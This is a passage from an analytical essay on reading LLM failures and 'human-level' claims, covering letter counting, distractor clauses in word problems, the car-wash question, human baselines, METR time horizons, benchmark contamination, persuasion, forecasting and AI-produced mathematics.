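The usual explanation of the strawberry mistake is that LLMs receive text as tokens, not individual letters. GPT-4o's software splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the mistake to a limit of perception. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) similarly argues that even a model that counted perfectly would give wrong answers if it had no information about which letters each token contained. If so, the second step of the robustness strategy fails, because being able to count is not enough to answer the question.

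However, the study that Grzankowski and colleagues cite for the mistake itself points to a different cause. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. The best model, GPT-4o, made errors on 17% of the words, and most of the others made errors on more than half. The models seldom reported letters that were not in the word, and they usually gave the right count for letters that occurred once, but errors were much more common when a letter occurred more than once. Error rates were similar whether two r's were in the same token or in separate tokens, whereas two in the same token should be harder to count if tokens were the main problem. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models could recognise the letters but could not count them reliably.

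Their instructions told the models to reply with only the counts, so the models couldn't write out their working first, which makes a large difference. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that GPT-4o found all three r's if the user first asked it to list the letters in order. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, gave the right answer without that help, though it took about 22 seconds.

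Tokens therefore explain only part of the mistake. They make spelling indirect, but answering immediately also gives a model little opportunity to count. The mistake revealed a limit on what the models of 2024 could do in one step, but not an inability to count. Today's reasoning models can list the letters before answering, or run a line of code if the harness allows it. "Strawberry" has also become a poor test, because people have discussed it so often online that a model could have memorised the answer.

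### Oliver's kiwis

In one math word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by researchers at Apple. Its researchers turned 100 school word problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers, then added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. The score of Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Even when the researchers first showed the models eight worked solutions to the same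 problem without the extra clause, many of the models' scores did not recover.

The models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested lacked a dependable way to tell which information mattered. The researchers suggest more broadly that LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data, but their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion. Tokenization doesn't explain the mistakes, because nothing hid the extra clause from the models. School problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model trained on many of them could well learn the bad shortcut of using every number it finds. But a model that could only copy familiar solutions should also struggle when the names and numbers change, and GPT-4o's score hardly moved when they did. When the researchers added two clauses that did affect the answer, o1-preview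 still scored 94.0%.

*DIMSUM* (2025) reports that even Llama 2 13B, an older and weaker model, solved the kiwi problem when given an outline that marked the small kiwis as background. This confirms that the arithmetic was not the difficulty. It does not show that the model could have ignored the clause about the small kiwis unaided, because the outline had already marked them as background.

The weakness was still present in September 2026, when *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) repeated the experiment with new clauses and better controls. Harmless filler that contained a number reduced accuracy by about 5 percentage points when models wrote out their working, and misleading clauses reduced it by about 10. Filler without a number made no detectable difference. Both the stray number and the meaning of the clause therefore contributed to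 the errors, but the extra length did not. The 10-point loss is much smaller than GPT-4o's loss of 32, but the clauses differed, so comparing the two figures does not cleanly measure progress.

### The car that has to come too

In late 2025 Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. The Indian Express reports that they told him to walk. A few months earlier, AI systems from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

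A similar question about a car wash spread on social media in February 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the person who posted it had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said "walk". *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

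*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to "salience bias": the question mentions the short distance but not the need to have the car there. Li and colleagues tested this on seven models whose probabilities they could read directly. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The models favoured driving more for the car wash than for the coffee shop, by roughly the same amount at every distance. But for six of the seven, the short distance outweighed this, and they switched to "drive" only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car therefore affected their answers, but only as one consideration among others, when it should have settled the matter.

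The right prompt can eliminate the mistake. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question. With a short instruction to reason in a structured way, the model gave the correct answer, "drive", in all 100 trials. When the same instruction was part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in products, the model's answer was "drive" in none of 20 trials. This looks like good evidence that the model has the ability even when it makes the mistake.

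Li and colleagues give a reason for caution. A model may say "drive" because it has noticed that the car must be there, or because driving is the safer answer to questions of this type. To tell these apart, they also ask questions in which the hidden requirement is gone, such as whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. They built 100 pairs of everyday questions, which differ by only a word or two, and scored each model by

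S = P(cautious option when required) − P(cautious option when not required).

A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, although it gets the original question right every time. The table gives some of the results for models as of July 2026, with S calculated before rounding.

| | Cautious option when required | Cautious option when not required | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
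| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Even so, nine of the ten models scored below it. Questions like Weeraman's, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of such trials. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

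Asking four of the models to think step by step, or to list what had to be true first, made almost no difference to their values of S, whereas asking models to show their working could fix the letter counting. The sceptic has a better argument in this case than in the other two, at least against models like GPT-5.4. But Claude Opus 4.6 no longer missed the hidden requirements, and its remaining errors came from adding requirements that weren't there.

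### Mistakes that people make

People also make predictable mistakes on easy questions. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a combination of two things to be more probable than one of them alone. They may think a shy man who loves books is more likely to be a librarian who writes poetry than a librarian. This can't be true, because every librarian who writes poetry is a librarian.

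Psychologists explain the conjunction fallacy by saying that people use a quick rule of thumb that works badly in certain cases, not that they are incapable of reasoning about probability. Grzankowski and colleagues ask why similar mistakes by LLMs should be stronger evidence that an ability is missing. Their closest parallel to the Moses illusion is an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. LLMs have given this answer even when the riddle stated that the mother had died. In both the illusion and the riddle, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer before the details are taken into account.

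The parallel shows that the first step of the robustness strategy is too strict as it stands, since nobody succeeds at every task they have the ability to do. It does not prove that the mistakes have the same causes, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a name for the double standard of excusing people's mistakes but not a model's. The philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced the term, "anthropofabulation", for the habit of judging other species against an inflated picture of human ability. If we count a model's mistakes, we should give people the same test and count theirs too, unless we have a reason to excuse only people's.

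### The sceptic's reply

Sceptics can offer such a reason. We have lived with other people all our lives and know roughly where they go wrong. The Yale Review points out that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, so we can safely assume that somebody who solves olympiad problems can also solve a simple addition problem about kiwis. This assumption fails with LLMs, which can do well at one task and badly at a similar one. Weeraman came to the same conclusion from his repair-shop question, writing that "it is not easy to tell when they will fail".

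This is a good reason to trust an LLM less than a person with the same test score. It is a weaker reason to deny that the LLM has the ability, because how well we can predict a system's errors depends partly on how long we have studied it. The conjunction fallacy also surprised people before psychologists documented it. Li and colleagues have begun similar work on LLMs, and anyone who knows their results can predict that an LLM is more likely to get a question wrong if it is about taking an object somewhere than if it is about opening hours. Such knowledge may go out of date faster than knowledge of human errors, though, because companies replace their models every few months and people's habits of thought change slowly.

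The sceptic can also say that competence is irrelevant. A driver who follows the chatbot's advice arrives at the repair shop without a car, and it doesn't help that a different prompt would have produced the right answer. Lin likewise thinks we should ask which tasks a system can reliably perform. This is right for anyone deciding whether to rely on a system, and what matters to them is how it performs in the product they will actually use.

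Competence still matters to developers, because knowing whether a model has an ability helps them work out what they could fix. If a model miscounts letters only when it has to answer at once, they can let it write out the letters first. If it cannot tell a relevant clause from an irrelevant one, extra time may not help, and they may have to train it differently.

Enthusiasts can also make their position impossible to refute if they blame every failure on the prompt, tokenization or some interference, just as the mimicry trap does for those who deny that models are competent. Such an explanation is useful only if it predicts something, such as that the failure will stop once the supposed obstacle is removed.

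### Which conclusions a failure supports

Research on false beliefs shows how to test whether a model's mistake has a cause other than a missing ability. In a well-known task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what she believes is inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original version, often failed to adjust its answer. Ullman concluded that the model probably did not represent other people's beliefs. Pi and colleagues (2025) suspected that it had instead failed to work out that a person can see through a transparent bag. When they stated this kind of fact outright, many of the errors disappeared, which suggests that much of the problem was missing knowledge about transparent bags.

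A failure is good evidence that a model lacks an ability if it recurs across many versions of a problem and persists after the likely obstacles are removed. Any help given to remove them must not do the tested step for the model, as the outline in the kiwi problem did. GPT-5.4's errors about cars and tyres come close to meeting this standard. They recurred across varied questions and persisted when prompts encouraged the model to think about requirements. They support the conclusion that GPT-5.4, in the version tested, could not be relied on to act on an unstated need to bring something along.

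Concluding from such mistakes that GPT-5.4 has no common sense requires a further argument about what common sense is. The more narrowly we define an ability, the easier it is to show that a model lacks it, and the less we learn from its absence about anything else. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. The strawberry mistake involves a narrow ability, counting letters without writing anything down, which GPT-4o mostly had but often failed to show. The mistake is poor evidence about the much broader ability to count.

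One model's failure is even weaker evidence about what LLMs in general can do. If a single model reliably solves new problems of the same kind, that disproves the claim that LLMs in general can't. The answer o1-preview gave about the letters in "strawberry" was early evidence of this kind. A success needs as much checking as a failure. A model that has memorised the kiwi problem will answer 190 whether or not it can ignore an irrelevant clause, and changing Oliver's name may not be enough to show whether it can.

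## What it means to perform at human level

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has claimed that ChatGPT is "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". The Yale Review, which quotes him, objects that claims like this rest on benchmarks rather than long assessments in real settings. Even to judge this as a claim about a benchmark, readers need to know which doctors took the test, which cases it contained, whether the doctors could look anything up, and how often the model has to be right to count as better.

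A claim that a model performs at human level has no definite meaning unless it specifies the people, the test, the conditions and the success rate. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about the number of days between two dates. It would probably beat passers-by who had ten seconds per question and no calendar. Payroll clerks with a calendar and five minutes per question might get 98 right and beat the model, unless it could run code. If a wrong answer meant missing a legal deadline, an employer might require 999 correct answers in 1,000, a standard that even the clerks would not meet.

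The people chosen for comparison may be easy to beat. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study that gave ChatGPT 3.5 the questions from 195 exchanges on a Reddit forum where physicians answer questions. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, but only 22% of the physicians'. These ratings of forum replies are weak evidence of how the same physicians would do with a patient in front of them.

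A single total can also hide large differences. Bengio and Conitzer, in *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?*, warn that a system and a group of people may get similar overall scores even though each is much better at some parts of the task. For example, on a test that is half letter counting and half translation, a model that scored 40% on counting and 90% on translation would get 65% overall. A person who scored 95% on counting and 35% on translation would get the same total, despite being much better at counting and much worse at translation.

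### What researchers should report

Published guidance on human baselines is mostly about reporting facts that researchers have often left out. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) examined claims that models had beaten people at language tasks. They found that descriptions of the human side lacked basics such as the number of participants, how researchers recruited them and how much their scores varied. One claim about image classification rested on a single human annotator, so nobody could know whether a second would have scored ten points higher.

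Cowley and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same questions where possible, or at least questions of matched difficulty. Researchers should run a small pilot to check that participants understand the task, and should not take part themselves. They also need to allow for tiredness, which may make a person's three-hundredth answer worse than the first but does not affect a program.

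*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for similar details. Developers should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, the resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI versions. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why. A report that meets these standards shows readers what was compared, but the comparison can still be unfair.

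### Fair conditions

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) borrows a standard of fairness from research on infants and animals. He calls a comparison "species-fair" if neither side fails merely because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. He describes three ways to achieve this, with examples from image recognition.

Researchers can build human limits into the machines they test. Tiny changes to a photograph, too small for people to see, could make image-recognition networks misidentify what it showed, and many researchers took this as proof that the networks process images very differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. Changes that made these networks mistake a cat for a dog had to include features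 that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

Researchers can also test people under a machine's constraints. One network had to pick from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why it gave a pattern of grey bars the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from labels on the same list, the people's choices matched the networks' more often than expected by chance.

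A fair comparison sometimes requires testing people and neural networks on different materials. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but below a critical size their accuracy drops suddenly. Funke and colleagues found the same sudden drop in networks when they tested them on patches selected for networks rather than people. Before that, networks' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually.

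Machines sometimes do worse than people even when the comparison is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and all nine performed at or near chance. Firestone argues that neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain this failure, so it is good evidence of a real difference between people and those networks.

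His rules suit researchers who want to compare abilities. The rules call for comparing a model that answers from its weights alone with a person doing mental arithmetic, and a model that runs code with a person who has a calendar. Employers instead want to know how the system and the clerk would each do with the tools available at work, even if the system's tools are better.

### Comparing machines with an ideal person

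Anthropofabulation, the double standard discussed earlier, commonly leads people to misjudge the human side of the comparison. Buckner (2021) explains in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that this inflated picture of human ability comes from introspection or tradition rather than experiments. People who hold it also treat the human way of doing something as the only way that counts.

He traces the problem to studies of apes. Researchers compared children who sat on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who faced strangers through Plexiglas. This difference was easy to overlook because people tend to assume that human ability doesn't depend on such help.

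A definition can have the same effect. Buckner discusses critics who say neural networks do not "really" learn, because a real learner could justify what it had learned with a formal demonstration. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk. He suspects words like "real" and "genuine" often let critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it.

The human raters in the car-wash study sometimes chose the cautious option unnecessarily, so a model is not below human level just because it sometimes does the same. A hospital may still reasonably require a system to make fewer mistakes than any doctor, but it should describe this as a demand for performance above human level.

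### An average person and a panel: ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025, shows how much "human level" depends on which people a system is compared with. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People averaged 60%, but every puzzle was solved by at least two people. A system that scores 73% is therefore 13 points above the average person and 27 points below the group's combined score of 100%.

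The gap between 60% and 100% does not require any brilliant puzzle-solvers. Suppose ten people try each puzzle, and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.4¹⁰ − (10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹) ≈ 0.998.

A panel of ten average people would therefore score nearly 100%. This assumes their results are independent, which is too generous, because people tend to fail the same puzzles. The panel also has an advantage over a real committee, because it gets credit when any two members find the answer, even if the other eight would have outvoted them. Ten runs of the model, scored by the same rule, would be a fairer comparison.

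Scores have since risen well past 73%. In February 2026, Google reported 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model, far above the average person's score but below the panel's. Developers now also compete on a successor, ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on it, although that score depends greatly on the choice of harness.

### How long a task: METR's time horizons

A percentage score on a puzzle test gives little idea of how much work a system could take over. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure based on human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

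METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR compares AI agents with human experts. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

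The figure measures how long the tasks take human experts, not how long GPT-5 can work. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The figure also does not show that GPT-5 matches an expert on two-hour tasks. METR leaves out the experts' failed attempts when it calculates their times, so the figure includes no human success rate to compare with the model's 50%. The experts also started each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

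Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

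### From half the time to most of the time

Few employers would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. A simple model of failure predicts how much shorter it should be. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any moment, at a constant rate of λ per hour of task length. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

P(t) = e^(−λt).

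The 50% horizon is −ln 0.5 / λ and the 80% horizon is −ln 0.8 / λ. The unknown rate cancels when one is divided by the other:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR measured its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, or 19% of 16 hours. A constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of about 5 hours.

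That is only weak evidence against a constant rate, because the estimate of the 50% horizon is so uncertain. Its interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a constant rate, an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of about 9.6 hours, which lies inside that interval. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on about another third. If failures came at the same constant rate on every task, GPT-5 would have a 63% chance of completing a 90-minute task, and would succeed six times out of six only 6.5% of the time. Six failures in a row would be rarer still, even on the 3-hour tasks. GPT-5's results must therefore have depended heavily on the particular task, and retrying would seldom have helped on the tasks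 it always failed.

Such differences between tasks can also lower the ratio. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and the rates vary among tasks of the same length, the 80% horizon is less than 0.32 times the 50% horizon. This could explain Claude Mythos Preview's low ratio, if that figure is accurate.

Professionals often need to be right far more than 80% of the time. For 99% reliability, the constant-rate formula multiplies the 50% horizon by ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 0.0145, which would reduce 16 hours to 14 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

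### Newer measurements

By November 2026 METR had begun to change its test, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes the new tasks as much longer and often more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

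*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports figures OpenAI published on its agents' performance in its own research work. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. They succeeded less than half the time on this work, even on tasks of a few hours, whereas Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours on METR's tasks.

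Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The two sets of figures come from different models, and OpenAI points out that its staff may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. Still, METR's own description gives reason to expect a gap. Its original tasks are self-contained and have clear answers that a program can check, and agents do worse on messier tasks or when people judge the overall quality of the work. Naam's evidence is strong evidence against reading a 16-hour horizon as two days of a researcher's job, but weaker evidence against the horizon as a measurement of METR's tasks.

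### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Comparisons with people also go wrong when a model's training data contains the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones.

Even modest contamination can make a model that only matches the average person appear to do better. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems, the same share as the average person, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. Its expected score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%.

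Critics can take this objection too far. Gilestro notes that people sometimes treat anything a model learned from its training data as disqualifying, although nobody disqualifies a lawyer for having been to law school. It is fair for people and models to prepare with old exam papers, but not with the answers to the exam they are about to take.

Some benchmarks are faulty even if their problems have never leaked. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems and uses automatic tests to check each attempted repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

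About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. An excellent programmer could therefore lose up to 16 points for writing correct code that fails the tests. A model that had memorized the original fixes could pass those tests by reproducing them, so a score of 95% may be worse evidence of programming ability than a score of 84%.

A correct answer can also come from a method that will fail elsewhere. The Yale Review describes a 2018 study in which a network classified pictures of skin lesions as harmless or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because pictures of malignant lesions often included one. A dermatologist with the same accuracy on the same pictures would be far safer to consult. To detect the difference, testers have to vary the questions, for instance by removing the rulers.

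### Exams designed for people

GPT-4 passed the Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers, with a score in the 90th percentile, according to a study that Gilestro cites. Even when the test, the conditions and the comparison group are all real, such a result may be weak evidence of how well the model would do as a lawyer.

An exam tests a small part of a profession's work to predict how well a candidate would do the rest. This works fairly well for people because examiners can assume a good deal about them, including, as The Yale Review points out, the unstated assumption that they have not memorised large portions of the internet. A person who answers hundreds of legal questions correctly has probably understood the law well enough to apply it to an unusual client. A model might reach the same score with much more recall and much less understanding.

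Examiners also leave out whatever nearly every candidate can do, because a question that everybody answers correctly doesn't help them tell good candidates from bad ones. No bar exam checks whether a lawyer knows that a car has to be present to be washed, or can remember what a client said last week. These omissions are harmless when testing people, but a model may fail at exactly the tasks left out.

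Testing a model on samples of the work itself avoids some of these assumptions, as long as the samples cover the different parts of the job. On OpenAI's research tasks, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of other models, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run them.

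## Tasks on which current systems match or exceed people

A famous test of conversation, the ability chatbots are named for, is a game the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21% of the time.

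The test reveals little about other abilities. GPT-4o can write programs and translate between languages, while ELIZA mostly rearranges the user's own words, yet they had the two lowest scores, which were about equal. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an earlier version in which participants talked to one partner at a time. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. Style and emotional tone influenced these judgments more than intelligence in the traditional sense. GPT-4.5's result is good evidence that an LLM can pass for a person in a short typed chat, but almost no evidence of whether it has other abilities, such as counting the days between two dates.

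### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is a harder conversational task. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite debaters. Each of them had made it to the semifinals or further at a leading international tournament, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours each preparing. They could also earn bonuses and prizes.

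The debaters shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points more than a control condition did. The AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1. Its total effect was about 12.9 points, or roughly one and a half times the debaters' effect.

This comparison meets most of the requirements for a claim about human level, because the paper reports who the people were, how they prepared and what they stood to gain. The typed format may still have favoured the AI, since debaters usually compete out loud and here could not use their voice or timing. Earlier research had also found that fact-filled conversations are especially good at shifting views on policy, and an LLM can produce relevant facts faster than anyone can type them. The result supports a claim only about typed arguments over policy, and a canvasser at the front door or a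 long-trusted friend might be more persuasive than either side was here.

### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments avoid contamination because nobody knows the answers when the forecasters make their predictions. One of the best known is the Metaculus Cup, which the forecasting platform Metaculus runs every season. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

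Developers have built a good deal around the LLMs in these systems. Some systems combine models from several companies, which research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. The British startup Mantic gives its system specialised data from behind paywalls. Developers can also give a system only the information available before some past event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and try again. Human forecasters can't practise repeatedly on the same question this way, because they remember the outcome.

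The spring 2026 Cup shows how much this extra work matters. A system from the startup Preseen came third, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A plainer bot, which combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service, came 33rd. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that this put the bot in the top 3% of 1,130 people, many of whom had hardly taken part, but only 33rd of the 54 who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions.

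The September win is weaker evidence than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says a Cup has about fifty questions, few enough that luck can strongly affect the result. If ten AIs and twenty people of equal skill entered a tournament, an AI would come first by chance a third of the time, and AIs would take at least three of the top five places about 19% of the time. Telling the Future, whose writer works with Preseen and so has an interest in the systems' success, compares the Cup results to those of exhibition matches.

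A better comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AIs with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records of prediction. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AIs had probably matched them overall. AIs had already matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from sources such as financial and economic data, where looking up many past values helps. On questions from prediction platforms, which the institute considers in some ways a better test of human-like skill, a system from the developer Cassi has since ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

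AIs that match people on these questions may not match them on others. Governments, for example, often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the institute had found AIs significantly worse at such conditional forecasts. The experts interviewed for that article thought AIs had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

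### Mathematics with known answers

A chatbot can present a mathematical proof, but producing one takes more than the ability to hold a conversation. One test of mathematical ability is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reports a score of 97.6% on a corrected set, or 42 of the 43 problems. The best score in July 2025, on the original 50 problems, was about 5%.

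Few mathematicians could solve problems from so many fields. But specialists wrote these problems and already knew the answers, so even a perfect score could not show that a model had gone beyond what mathematicians know.

### Mathematics that nobody had solved

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such problems, chose them from 652 still open in August 2026. He picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a solution to any of them deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

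A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program then checks that the proof establishes the original statement and not an easier one.

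GPT-6 Astra proved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Neither had a known proof when the researchers set the test. The score may understate the model's ability, because Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that writing a proof in Lean is a burden on top of finding it. Mathematicians usually write their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

The two proofs show that a current system can sometimes produce new mathematics that specialists would value, but not that it is a better mathematician than people are. Bloom could choose only from problems that people had failed to solve, so any system that solved one would look superhuman. People would look just as superior on a set of 68 problems that they had solved and GPT-6 Astra had not.

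### The 722 manuscripts

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI had published on 6 October. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families of related results and came largely from a model OpenAI had not released.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of the problems.

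OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had such proofs. These results deserve the most confidence, because readers can check the proofs in Lean without trusting OpenAI or the model. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, that the problem was open, and that the answer matters.

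Human readers have to check the other manuscripts, and they soon found problems. Within a day or so, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. These 17 make up 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but the overall error rate is unknown because experts have yet to examine most of the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

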